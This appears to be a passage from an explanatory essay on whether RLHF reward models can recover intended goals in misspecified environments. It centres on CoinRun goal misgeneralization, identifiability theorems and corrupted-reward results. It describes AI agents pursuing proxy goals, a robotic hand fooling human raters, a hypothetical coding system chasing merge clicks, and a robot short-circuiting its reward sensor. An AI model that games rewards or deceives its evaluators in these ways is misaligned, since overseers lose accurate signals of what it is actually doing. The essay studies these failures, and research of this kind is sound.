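# Can human preferences and reward modelling recover the intended goal when the training environment is misspecified?

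## The CoinRun failure and how reward modelling works

Reward modelling is a method for training AI systems on human judgement. People compare examples of a system's behaviour, a neural network called the reward model learns to predict their answers, and the system then trains to score well on those predictions. The whole procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It suits tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but have no formula for it. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that, for today's language models, it is one component of post-training, which turns a model trained mainly on web text into something useful.

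Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers didn't intend, even though all the feedback it received in training was correct. Whether reward modelling can fix this is less obvious than it seems. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a video game simple enough that we can say fairly exactly what went wrong.

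### CoinRun

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment one step at a time. At each step it receives an observation, takes an action and gets a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent to maximise its total reward. The result is a policy, the learned rule by which the agent chooses its actions. In CoinRun, the policy uses a 64 by 64 pixel colour image to choose one of seven actions, according to *Instance based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020). The policy has to earn a lot of reward in training, but it doesn't have to contain any representation of the reward.

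*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov et al., 2018) introduced CoinRun to measure how well agents perform on levels they have never seen. A character starts at the far left of each level and a single coin lies at the far right, with stationary and moving obstacles in between. Touching an obstacle kills the character. The only reward is a fixed positive one for collecting the coin. A level ends when the character dies or collects the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. A program generates each level from a number, so researchers can create as many levels as they need. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did substantially worse on new levels than on familiar ones, and the gap was still noticeable with 16,000 training levels.

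The training distribution is the set of situations an agent meets in training, together with how often each occurs. CoinRun's is broad in most respects. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which describes a later and harder version of the game, lists what the generator varies: the number and type of platform sections, the location of crates, and the location and type of obstacles (saws, pacing enemies, chasms). The list does not include the coin's position. Cobbe and colleagues also drew their test levels from the same distribution as their training levels, so an agent that ignored the coin and simply headed for the right-hand end could have achieved an excellent score on their test.

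In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. The coin was worth 10 and always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested the agents on levels where the coin lay at a random spot that the character could reach. The agents generally ran past it and continued competently to the right-hand end, where there was nothing to collect. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) also uses the modified game, and videos on its companion page show the character dodging monsters all the way to the end. The level eventually runs out of time with a reward of zero.

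The intended goal in CoinRun is to get the coin, and reaching the right-hand end of the level is a proxy goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a proxy goal as one that encourages similar behaviour to the intended goal in the training environment and different behaviour in new ones. A level with the coin in the middle is a distinguishing situation because the two goals require different moves there. The agents encountered no such level until the test.

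Langosco and colleagues try to make precise what it means for an agent to have a "goal". Let τ be the agent's trajectory, the record of what it does in a test level. One can explain τ as the behaviour of something pursuing a reward, or as the output of a mechanism that merely maps inputs to moves. The first explanation gives τ a probability p_agt(τ), averaged over many possible reward functions, and the second gives it p_dev(τ), averaged over many possible mechanisms. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and p_agt(τ) is larger than p_dev(τ) on average. An agent that gets stuck against a crate also earns a low reward, but pursuit of a reward explains its trajectory poorly, so its failure counts as one of capability. Shah and colleagues add the condition that the agent must be capable of the intended task in the new situation.

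Langosco and colleagues concede that the probabilities in the formal definition quickly become intractable to compute in large environments, and they checked the definition only in a small grid world. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) observes that the definition does not specify what counts as a low reward. Neither limitation matters much in CoinRun. A character that avoids every saw and pit and finishes beside a bare wall with zero points is acting purposefully, and zero is clearly a low reward.

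### A wrong reward and a misspecified environment

The CoinRun failure can look like the result of a badly written reward function, which is a common mistake. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot whose reward depends on how little clutter is visible. The robot may stuff things into the wrong cabinets and under tables. Hiding the clutter earns the reward, so the fault lies in the reward function.

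Langosco and colleagues give a simple way to tell this case from theirs, which is to check how the bad behaviour scores on the training reward. If the reward is wrong, the bad behaviour scores well, as when the robot gets full reward for hiding the clutter. The CoinRun agent gets no reward when it runs past the coin, and this is correct, because the reward was given only for collecting coins, both in training and in the test.

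The problem was the set of levels. A training environment is misspecified when the intended goal and a proxy goal never or hardly ever lead to different behaviour in it. CoinRun with the coin always in the same place is a clear example. Shah and colleagues likewise argue that the feedback was correct but underspecified, since more than one goal was consistent with it.

The line between the two faults is arguably thinner than this suggests. Suppose the designers had mistakenly rewarded contact with the right-hand wall. On the training levels, agents would have received that reward at almost the same moments as the correct one, and there is little reason to think they would have turned out differently. Langosco and colleagues accept that a badly chosen reward can produce similar failures when it works in training and breaks down elsewhere. The distinction still matters for the repair, because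 designers can look for a better reward when theirs is wrong, but CoinRun's reward was already correct.

Langosco and colleagues name two conditions they consider necessary for failures like CoinRun's: the training situations must be varied enough to teach robust skills, and a proxy must track the intended goal in training but diverge from it later. Even when both hold, the goal an agent learns in a misspecified environment depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and training algorithm to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit equally well. Proxies have an advantage because they are often simpler than the intended goal or achieved more frequently. In CoinRun, "go right" appears to have been easier to learn than "go to the coin".

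### How reward modelling works

Training agents on human judgement is older than the current method. Lambert's short history starts with TAMER, in which people scored an agent's actions as it went along and the scores were used to train a reward model. This was hard to do with deep neural networks because such agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, too much for people to grade. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people about less than 1% of the agent's experience and trained a second network to predict their judgements of the rest.

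Their procedure is a loop. The agent starts with an untrained policy, so it acts more or less at random. The program cuts clips of one to two seconds from the agent's behaviour and shows a person two of them. The person says which clip is better, that they are equally good, or that they can't be compared, in which case the program discards the pair. This judgement is called a preference comparison, and it took the contractors in the experiments three to five seconds on average. The program then fits the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far. Meanwhile, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy, using the reward model's output instead of the game's own reward. As the policy improves, the program cuts clips from its new behaviour for the person to compare.

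Fitting a reward model to comparisons takes some way of getting from numbers to choices, because the model puts out a number and the person only ever says "this one". Christiano and colleagues used a formula that goes back to the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B))

A and B are the two clips. The reward model assigns a reward to every step of a clip, and r(A) and r(B) are the sums of those rewards over each clip. The function exp raises e, about 2.718, to the power of its input, so the result is positive even when the sum is negative. The fraction is therefore A's share of the total, and P is the model's predicted probability that the person will choose A.

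Suppose clip A shows the character taking the coin and clip B shows it dropping into a chasm, and the reward model currently gives them scores of 3 and 1. Then P is about 20.1 / (20.1 + 2.7), or 0.88. If the scores were equal, P would be 0.5. P depends only on the difference between the scores. Adding 5 to both multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, which cancels. Because the comparisons don't determine the reward's absolute level, Christiano and colleagues rescaled the model's output to a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation before training the policy on it. They compare the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

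Training changes the reward model's parameters so that it gives high probability to the choices people made. For each comparison, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. If the person picks the coin clip in the example, the penalty is about 0.13. If the model had scored the clips the other way round, the penalty would have been about 2.1 and the correction larger. A tie counts half towards each clip. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that one response in ten is random, because people make mistakes at a steady rate even when the right answer is obvious. This assumption keeps the predicted probability from going above 95%.

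They trained several reward models at once and asked people to compare the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differed most. They call this heuristic crude, and it made performance worse on some tasks. Choosing pairs this way helps only if the predictions differ for some of the candidate clips.

With 700 human comparisons per task, agents in simulated robotics came close to agents that trained on the true reward. Results on Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons, were more mixed. The method matched or beat ordinary training on some games, but on Q\*bert the agent never got past the first level with real human feedback. In the most persuasive demonstration, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. It was unclear how anyone would write a reward function for that task.

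The loop needs its last step, the return to the person with fresh clips. Christiano and colleagues tried leaving it out, so that all comparisons came from the beginning of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never scored any, and repeated the same rally indefinitely. The reward model had been trained only on early play and had captured only part of the true reward. A reward model is therefore reliable at best near the visited states, the situations the agent reaches during training, and fresh clips keep it up to date as the agent reaches new ones. In CoinRun, an agent can visit many states without ever encountering a coin in the middle of a level.

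*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gave reward modelling its name and turned the technique into a general research programme. It divides the problem of getting an agent to do what its user intends into two parts. The reward model learns what to achieve, and the policy learns how to achieve it. The programme assumes that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. CoinRun satisfies the second assumption about as well as any task could, since a child can see whether the character got the coin. Difficulty in judging outcomes therefore would not explain a failure of reward modelling there.

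From 2019, researchers applied the method to language models, and it became famous with ChatGPT. The person now compares two answers to a prompt instead of two clips. The parts of the loop often run one after the other rather than simultaneously, but a policy still trains on a separate reward model.

### Where the goal can be lost

Leike and colleagues hoped that reward modelling would solve every problem caused by giving an agent the wrong incentives. The method is appealing when the reward is wrong, because people who see a robot pushing clutter under the table can say that they dislike it. CoinRun's reward is not wrong, however, so human judgement would need to do something other than correct it. Reward modelling also uses two networks instead of one, and either the reward model or the policy could fail to learn that the coin is the goal.

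The reward model may learn the proxy, reaching the right-hand end of the level, instead of the goal, taking the coin. People who compare clips from the training levels correctly prefer those in which the character takes the coin, but the character also reaches the right-hand end in those clips. A model that scores reaching the end can therefore predict their choices about as well as one that scores taking the coin. Reward models can generalize badly even from correctly labelled data, which *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) lists among the basic difficulties of the method. Leike and colleagues wanted reward models to be accurate on states the agent has never visited, but wrote that it was unclear what a principled solution would be.

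A good fit to the comparisons is limited evidence that the reward model has captured the intended goal. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) stresses that the learned reward is only a surrogate for what people value. A reward model can be accurate on average over the observed comparisons but overrate behaviour that was rare or absent in the data, and optimising the policy for high reward can move it towards that behaviour.

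The other possibility is that the reward model is right and the policy learns the proxy anyway. Casper and colleagues list this as a separate problem, in which a policy does badly in deployment although every reward in training was correct. Leike and colleagues call the general phenomenon the "reward-result gap", meaning the difference between the reward an agent gets and the reward it seems to be optimizing. The original CoinRun experiment is a pure example, with no reward model involved. If a flawless reward model were added, it would reward the policy for reaching the coin at the right-hand end of the training levels, just as the game did. The policy would receive the same rewards as before, so there is no obvious reason for it to learn anything different.

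Shah and colleagues imagine a more worrying version. A company trains a programming system on human comparisons of its code, and reviewers merge the code they find good enough. The system ends up pursuing clicks on the "merge" button. In training, writing useful code is the best way to get those clicks, so the rewards don't distinguish this goal from the goal of writing useful code. The story is hypothetical, and they say its details are implausible, but it has the same structure as the CoinRun failure.

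Both cases assume that people judge correctly what they see, but sometimes they don't. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which people trained a simulated robotic hand to grasp an object, judging its attempts from flat images. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked like a grasp. Better camera angles might fix that error of judgement, but they can't show a person whether an agent is pursuing the coin or the right-hand end of the level when both are in the same place.

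Finding out whether the reward model or the policy learned the wrong goal requires moving the coin and testing the two networks separately. The reward model can be tested with two clips, one of the character taking a coin in mid-level and one of it reaching an empty right-hand end. If the model scores the empty end higher, it has learned the wrong goal, and further training against it on the new levels would only reinforce the mistake. If it scores the coin higher but the agent still runs past, the fault is in the policy. The prospects are then better, because the model can penalize the agent for running past the coin. Leike and colleagues note that fine-tuning can sometimes recover a policy as long as the reward model is intact.

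Casper and colleagues classify both failures as fundamental, meaning that fully overcoming them would take a method that is no longer a form of RLHF, though they call the boundary soft. How much of this strong claim holds depends on what people are allowed to do. For the agent to go for the coin, the reward model has to rank the coin above the right-hand end, and the policy has to learn from situations in which that ranking affects its reward. Can people meet both conditions by comparing clips of the states the agent visits, if the coin is in its usual place in all of them? If not, what else do they have to supply?

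## Theory: what feedback can and cannot determine

Comparisons of clips from ordinary CoinRun levels do not determine whether a reward model scores reaching the coin higher than reaching the right-hand end, no matter how many comparisons people make. A reward model with only two parameters is enough to show why, and how little extra information would settle the question.

### A reward model with two weights

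Suppose the model gives a clip w_c points if the character takes the coin and w_e points if the character reaches the right-hand end. On the training levels the coin lies at the end, so every clip shows both events or neither. For a successful clip against an unsuccessful one, the Bradley-Terry formula gives

P(success preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w_c + w_e)))

When two events always appear together in the clips, the reward model's predictions depend only on the sum of their weights. If people pick the successful clip in 98.2% of comparisons and err in the rest, the best-fitting sum is 4, and all pairs of weights with that sum fit equally well. But these pairs can make very different predictions when a clip shows one event without the other.

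| Weights (w_c, w_e) | P(both events preferred to neither) | P(coin only preferred to end only) |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| (0, 4) | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| (2, 2) | 0.982 | 0.5 |

A model with weights (4, 0) has learned the intended goal, one with (0, 4) has learned the proxy, and one with (2, 2) gives them equal weight. More comparisons from the training levels would estimate the sum of the weights more precisely, but would not show how it is divided between the goal and the proxy. Comparing two successful clips doesn't help, since their scores are equal whatever the weights. Picking pairs on which several reward models disagree, as Christiano and colleagues did, doesn't help either, because these three models agree on every pair from the training levels.

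Suppose a person compares two clips from a level with the coin in the middle. In clip A the character takes the coin but never reaches the end, and in clip B it reaches the end without the coin. The person picks A. Training moves each weight by the step size times the slope of log P, where P is the predicted probability of choosing A. The slope is 1 − P for w_c and −(1 − P) for w_e. Starting from (2, 2), P is 0.5, so a step size of 1 changes the weights to (2.5, 1.5) and raises P to 0.73. The weights still sum to 4, so the fit to the training clips is unchanged. A model that starts from the proxy, (0, 4), needs three such comparisons before it scores the coin higher than the end.

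A real reward model has many parameters and takes pixels as input, so a single comparison would have messier effects, and the number three is only illustrative. Ordinary clips would still provide information about the sum, and learning about the difference would still require a clip that separates the coin from the end.

### What unlimited comparisons leave open

Researchers met this problem earlier in inverse reinforcement learning, where a program observes someone's behaviour and infers which reward they are maximising. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate two reasons why the reward can remain unknown. Representational unidentifiability arises because the same preferences can be written as different reward functions. Adding the same amount to every state's reward, or multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number,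 never changes which behaviour is best, so it doesn't matter which version the program finds. Experimental unidentifiability, which does matter, arises when two reward functions make the same behaviour best in the environment where the person was observed but different behaviour best in another.

Their example is a grid in which an agent always takes a shortest path to a square x, and some of the shortest paths run through another square, y. The agent's moves fit two explanations: only x is rewarding, or y is also worth a little and the agent passes through it whenever that doesn't lengthen its route. Moving the walls makes it possible to tell which is right. In one new layout, the agent's moves show that y is rewarding. In another, the agent goes to y instead of x because x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4. CoinRun's training levels resemble the original grid, since the way to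 the coin is also the way to the right-hand end.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives a general condition under which ambiguity about the reward function is harmless. Let R be a reward function and let f(R) be everything that a given kind of data would reveal about it in unlimited quantity. The data cannot distinguish between reward functions with the same f(R), and the paper calls the grouping of reward functions by f(R) the invariance partition of f. Let g(R) be whatever the designer wants to compute from the reward, such as the best policy in some environment. Unlimited data of this kind are guaranteed to determine g(R) if any two reward functions with the same f(R) also have the same g(R).

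In the two-weight model, f(R) is the sum of the weights, and each group is a line of weight pairs with the same sum. If g(R) is the best policy on ordinary levels, every pair on the line w_c + w_e = 4 gives the same policy, so the ambiguity is harmless. If g(R) is instead the best policy on levels with a moved coin, different pairs on that line give opposite policies. Whether comparisons identify the reward "well enough" therefore depends on the levels on which the agent will later run.

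The rewards that comparisons can determine depend on which clips people see. A transition is a state, an action and the state that follows. Skalse and colleagues call a transition impossible if the environment's rules never produce it, and unreachable if no possible course of play from a starting position includes it. Suppose people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry probabilities exactly and people compare every possible clip, including clips that begin in the middle of play. Unlimited comparisons then determine the reward of every possible transition, but the rewards of impossible transitions could be anything. If people compare only whole episodes from the starting positions, the rewards of unreachable transitions could also be anything.

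The difference between impossible and unreachable transitions matters for CoinRun. If the coin's position is part of the state, collecting a coin in mid-level is possible under the game's rules but unreachable on the training levels, because none of them starts with a coin there. Human judgments of episodes from those levels therefore don't determine the reward for this transition, though they would if people also judged a clip that starts with a coin in mid-level. The theorem about every possible clip depends on somebody producing such clips of states the agent never reaches.

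Feedback on whole episodes leaves one more kind of change to the reward undetermined, called potential shaping. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any score attached to states and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Along an episode the added terms cancel, apart from the one for the starting state, so potential shaping doesn't change which policy is best as long as the discount factor stays the same.

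Richer feedback than a choice between A and B would still leave the rewards of unreachable transitions undetermined. Skalse and colleagues show this for a learner that receives the exact total reward of every episode the agent could produce. People who sometimes make mistakes when comparing clips are more informative than people who never do, because how often they err on a pair reveals how far apart the two clips are in value, while faultless choices reveal only the order. This result relies heavily on the exact form of the noise and on people judging each pair many times, so it doesn't justify preferring careless raters.

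### When the rules of the environment change

Moving the coin changes which states an agent can reach. The dynamics, the rules by which actions lead to new states, can also change, as when a robot moves from a simulator to the real world. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that after such a change in dynamics, a wide class of data guarantees nothing about the best policy.

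Suppose a jump from a ledge lands on platform A or platform B with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for either landing, and another gives 2 for A and 0 for B. Both average 1 per jump, so anyone who maximises expected reward behaves the same under both. If the ledge then ices over and the jump lands on B nine times out of ten, the averages become 1 and 0.2, and whether the jump is worth making may depend on which reward function is correct.

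S′-redistribution changes rewards while keeping every action's expected reward constant. The theorem applies when S′-redistribution under the training dynamics leaves the data unaffected and the new dynamics differ from the training dynamics in at least one state. The reward functions that fit the data then do not all have the same best policies in the new environment. On Skalse and Abate's distance measure, which has a maximum of 1, these reward functions can be 1 apart even after a tiny change in the dynamics. A parallel theorem for a change of discount factor applies to data that potential shaping leaves unaffected, in any environment where the agent's actions make some difference to what happens next.

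The result on new dynamics requires rewards that can depend on where an action leads. It covers the standard models of demonstrations, in which a program sees how a person acts and assumes that they act optimally or nearly so. It does not cover comparisons of arbitrary clips in the same way, because the person sees where the character landed. If people have compared every possible clip, each of the two landings has its own reward, and those rewards remain correct on the icy ledge. Skalse and colleagues' theorem on clips shows that comparisons stop being sufficient when the new dynamics allow a transition that was impossible in training. The advantage of comparisons over demonstrations does not help with CoinRun, because the troublesome transition is missing from the clips.

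### Low training error and high regret

The discussion so far has assumed that no clips separate the two goals. In a large and varied set of training levels, such clips may only be rare, and unlimited data would then eventually identify the right goal. With limited data, the reward model's accuracy overstates how well it has learned that goal.

Suppose one comparison in a thousand pairs a coin-only clip with an end-only clip, and people prefer the coin-only clip. A model with the right weights, (4, 0), has an average penalty of 0.018 per comparison, while a model with the proxy weights, (0, 4), has an average penalty of 0.022. This difference would be easy to miss among ordinary fluctuations. In a set of 5,500 comparisons, the number Christiano and colleagues used for their Atari games, it would come from only five or six answers. Yet an agent that optimises the proxy weights gains nothing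 from picking up coins on levels where the coin has been moved. Its regret, the true reward it loses by not following the best policy, can be as large as the game allows.

The size of this gap depends on coverage, meaning how well the labelled examples represent the behaviour that the agent will eventually choose between. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) bounds regret in a setting common with language models, where a penalty discourages the policy from moving far from a reference policy. The bound multiplies the reward model's error on the labelled examples, which shrinks as labels accumulate, by a coverage factor. This factor compares the labelled examples with a range of behaviour between what the learned reward would produce and what the true reward would produce. The error is bounded if the rewards are, but the coverage factor can be arbitrarily large, so a small error does not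 by itself guarantee low regret.

Better labelling can't make up for behaviour that the data doesn't cover at all. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) studies a learner that chooses which parts of a fixed pool of recorded behaviour to have labelled. If the pool lacks a direction in feature space that the best policy uses, no strategy for choosing labels can recover that direction from labels alone. In the two-weight model, ordinary clips have features (1, 1) or (0, 0), so a pool of them covers only the direction (1, 1). This is enough for ordinary levels, where the best policy also produces (1, 1). On a level with a moved coin, the best policy can produce (1, 0), which the pool doesn't cover.

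*Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves a lower bound on regret over a family of problems with a given coverage budget. In the worst case, no learner can avoid regret from using a model that can't represent the true reward exactly, or regret from having finite data. Regret may be much lower on a particular problem, but a reward model's good score on held-out comparisons doesn't guarantee a good outcome when an agent optimises it.

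### Undetermined does not mean wrong

The theorems describe the whole set of reward functions that fit the data, but a learning algorithm returns only one of them, and it could be the right one. These results therefore don't prove that a reward model trained on ordinary levels will learn the wrong goal. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that if the states an agent can reach in training are very different from those it can reach later, the learned reward will mostly depend on the algorithm's inductive bias.

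The two-weight model shows how such a bias can arise. If training starts from (0, 0), both weights receive identical updates, and the model ends at (2, 2), indifferent. But if the network registers the end of the level twice as strongly as the coin, perhaps because a wall fills more of the picture, reaching the end adds 2w_e to the score. Each update also moves w_e twice as far as w_c, so the end contributes four times as much to the score as the coin. When a successful clip scores 4, the end accounts for 3.2 points and the coin for 0.8, and the model gives the coin-only clip a probability of 0.08. If the network registered the coin twice as strongly instead, the contributions would be reversed and the model would learn the intended goal from the same comparisons.

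The objection is therefore correct, but it leaves open whether designers can count on a favourable bias. Even a deliberately chosen bias can fail to recover the true rewards. Amin and Singh tested a classic rule for choosing among the reward functions that fit, which favours rewards concentrated on few states. They used mazes of 100 squares in which one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing, so the rule suited the true rewards fairly well. Observing the agent's complete policy in a single maze still left an error of more than 5 points on the worst square, even with the best of the 100 mazes and the best setting of the rule.

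Designers could also check which goal the reward model has learned, but they would need clips that distinguish the two goals. If they have such clips, they can ask people to label them and add them to the training data, which makes the bias matter much less. Relying on the bias makes most sense when nobody has thought of the proxy, but then designers can't check which goal the model has learned.

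There is a more cautious option, which is to act well under every reward function that fits. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that most existing methods take an arbitrary member of this set, the feasible set, and proceed as if it were the truth. They propose choosing the option x that solves

min over x of (max over r in the feasible set of L(r, x))

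where L(r, x) is the loss from choosing x if r is the true reward. The value of this minimum is the loss the designer must be prepared for, and they call it the uninformativeness of the feedback for the task.

Their example is a road with balls, squares and triangles on it, which a simulated person, Alice, values at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 respectively. The task is to estimate how strongly Alice prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true answer is 0.39, but after six pieces of feedback the answer could still be anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. An arbitrary reward function from the feasible set could give an estimate wrong by 1.64.

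In CoinRun, the character can take the coin or reach the end. If neither weight is negative and there is time for only one of the two, the same reasoning leads to choosing between them at random with equal odds. Going for the coin could lose 4 points, if the true weights are (0, 4), and going for the end could lose as many, whereas the random choice has an expected loss of at most 2. If there is time for both, the robust plan is to touch the right-hand wall first and then go back for the coin, because taking the coin ends the level. Such an agent would take a detour but would collect its coins without being told the goal. However, it needs a feasible set that contains the coin and the end as separate candidates, and for a network that reads pixels the set of candidates is enormous. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, handles only the estimation of preferences between two policies.

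### Feedback about states the agent is not in

If more answers about the same clips can't help, the next thing to try is answers about other states. The clearest theory of such feedback comes from work on a different fault, in which the reward signal is false in some states. In CoinRun every reward was true, but two goals coincided. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) considers cases like a household robot that finds it can get the maximum reward reading by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its reward sensor. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state, and the paper calls such states self-observing. The robot therefore gets readings about the shower only while standing in it, so nothing ever contradicts the false reading.

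The problem provably has no solution without further assumptions. If any true reward function and any pattern of false readings are possible, then every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy. The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. In the mirror world, every true reward r becomes 1 − r, and the sensor faults change so that all the readings stay the same. An agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves identically in both. If it earns a total of G over t steps in the original world, it earns t − G in the mirror world.

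Let M and m be the largest and smallest totals that any policy could earn in the original world. The largest possible total in the mirror world is then t − m. The agent's regret is M − G in the original world and G − m in the mirror world. These add up to M − m, which is the regret of the worst policy, so in at least one of the worlds the agent's regret is at least half that of the worst policy. The weights (4, 0) and (0, 4) form a similar pair for CoinRun. Everything in training looks the same under both, and an agent that can only do one thing on a level where the coin has moved must do badly under one of them.

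Some limit on the false readings is therefore necessary. Everitt and colleagues assume that at most q states are corrupt, meaning that readings taken there may be false, and that the designers may have made certain other states safe. These assumptions are still not enough for ordinary reinforcement learning. In some cases they construct, even an agent that correctly accounts for possible false readings has nearly the worst possible regret. Decoupled feedback, which can give an agent in one state information about the value of another, does help.

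Their smallest example has two states, s1 and s2, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one state is corrupt. An ordinary agent reads 0 in s1 and 1 in s2. The true rewards could be (0, 1) if neither reading is false, (0, 0) if s2 is corrupt, or (1, 1) if s1 is corrupt. The agent can rule out only (1, 0), which would require both states to be corrupt. Suppose instead that the agent receives readings about both states wherever it is, and reads (0, 1) in both s1 and s2. The true rewards must then be (0, 1), because any other values would make both sets of readings false, which would require both states to be corrupt.

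The general theorem requires that the agent can observe each state's reward either from a safe state or from more than 2q different states. One observation from a safe state is enough. Among more than 2q states, at most q can give a wrong reward, so the majority is right. If the agent can also get from any state to any other, some policy learns the whole true reward function in a finite expected time. The bound on that time is too large to be useful for planning. It includes a factor of the number of actions raised to the power 2D, where D is roughly the longest trip between two states. For CoinRun's seven actions and a D of only 10, this factor is about 8 × 10¹⁶. However, the proof uses a random walk, and a sensible method of exploration should need far less time.

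Everitt and colleagues then ask which kinds of feedback meet the condition. Ordinary reinforcement learning meets it only if there are no false readings. Watching a person act gives information mainly about states a few steps away, which may not provide enough observers. Stories can describe almost any state and reach the agent almost anywhere. Careful human evaluations of chosen situations can take place while the agent is safely back in the laboratory. Everitt and colleagues judge that stories and careful evaluations would work under reasonably realistic assumptions.

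None of the readings in CoinRun are false, so q is zero and the requirement of more than 2q observers becomes a requirement of at least one. Each state's value must be observable from some state that the agent reaches. Ordinary training doesn't meet this requirement, because the value of a mid-level coin is observable only from a level with a mid-level coin, and training contains no such level. A single truthful report about that value, received anywhere, would fill the gap. Majority voting, which the original theorem relies on mainly, becomes irrelevant, because even unanimous and correct answers about ordinary clips can't distinguish the coin from the end of the level as the goal.

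In the theorem, the agent receives reports about randomly chosen states and eventually hears about all of them. No such procedure will cover every possible arrangement of a video game, so a person or program has to think of the coin in the middle of the level as a situation worth asking about.

### Learning from several tasks

Designers can change the environment so that people and agents encounter unvisited states, rather than asking about those states. Amin and Singh show that an experimenter with complete control of the environment can estimate every state's reward. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states by giving the observed agent choices between pairs of states. For every other state s, the agent then chooses between staying in s and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. The reward of s can be calculated from the value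 of α at which the agent's choice flips. Each environment can test all the states at once and halve the remaining uncertainty about each, so the number of environments needed grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε the permitted error.

Nobody has such control in practice, so another experiment changed only the walls of the 100-square mazes. The error fell to about 0.27 after 25 mazes that an algorithm chose for their informativeness, compared with more than 5 for the best single maze. The better of two methods for generating mazes at random reduced it to 0.97. Most of the improvement came from variety alone, though the random mazes eventually stopped providing much new information.

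*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies the case where environments cannot be chosen freely. An agent works for the same person on a series of tasks. Each task has a stated reward, such as completing a parallel parking manoeuvre, and the person also has standing preferences that apply to every task, such as not boxing in the neighbouring cars. The agent has to learn these preferences. It proposes a policy for each task. If the policy falls short of the best one by more than ε, this counts as a mistake and the person demonstrates what they would have done.

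If the agent may choose the tasks, a number of demonstrations proportional to log(1/ε) is enough to identify the preferences, regardless of the number of states. If the tasks come from outside, possibly in the most awkward order, an algorithm can still limit the number of mistakes. It keeps track of a region containing all the preferences that remain possible and acts on the region's centre. Each mistake, together with the demonstration, rules out one side of a cut through the centre, so the region shrinks by at least a fixed factor. It can't shrink forever, because a small ball around the true preferences always survives. With d weights, each between −1 and 1, the number of mistakes is at most

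2d(d + 1) log(4√d / ε)

For an ε of 0.1, this comes to 48 mistakes with two weights and about 121,000 with 100 weights. Some of this growth is unavoidable, since Amin and colleagues also prove that an adversary can force a number of mistakes proportional to d log(1/ε).

The bound limits how many mistakes the agent makes, but not when it makes them. If the same task keeps recurring, the agent can copy the first demonstration and make no further mistakes, while learning nothing more about the person's preferences. The same is true of an agent that collects every coin on 100,000 ordinary levels. It still has all the mistakes that the theorem allows ahead of it, and may make the first one when a coin is first moved. Amin and colleagues' guarantee is therefore most useful where mistakes do little harm and a person is there to correct them.

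They also examine an intermediate case, where the environment is fixed but the agent can choose the stated reward for each task. The preferences are then identifiable only if the available policies differ in every direction of the feature space. On ordinary CoinRun levels they don't, because every outcome is (1, 1) or (0, 0), so the coin and end features never differ. Offering extra points for speed or for finishing would produce more feedback but provide no information about preferences between the coin and the end. A level in which a policy can get the coin without reaching the end, or reach the end without getting the coin, would add the missing variation.

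If a person responds to a mistake by demonstrating the whole task from the start, they may never reach the state where the agent went wrong, and their demonstration may be irrelevant to the mistake. Amin and colleagues instead have the person take over from the state in which the agent erred. In CoinRun, the person would take control as the character runs past the coin, and turn back.

All these results concern what a learner can find out about the reward, and they generally assume that an agent that knows the reward can work out the best behaviour. A CoinRun policy does not work out its behaviour from the reward in this way. On ordinary levels, a successful episode earns it 4 points whether the reward model's weights are (0, 4) or (4, 0), so a corrected reward model can change its behaviour only through levels that separate the coin from the end.

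## Experiments in which the reward was already correct

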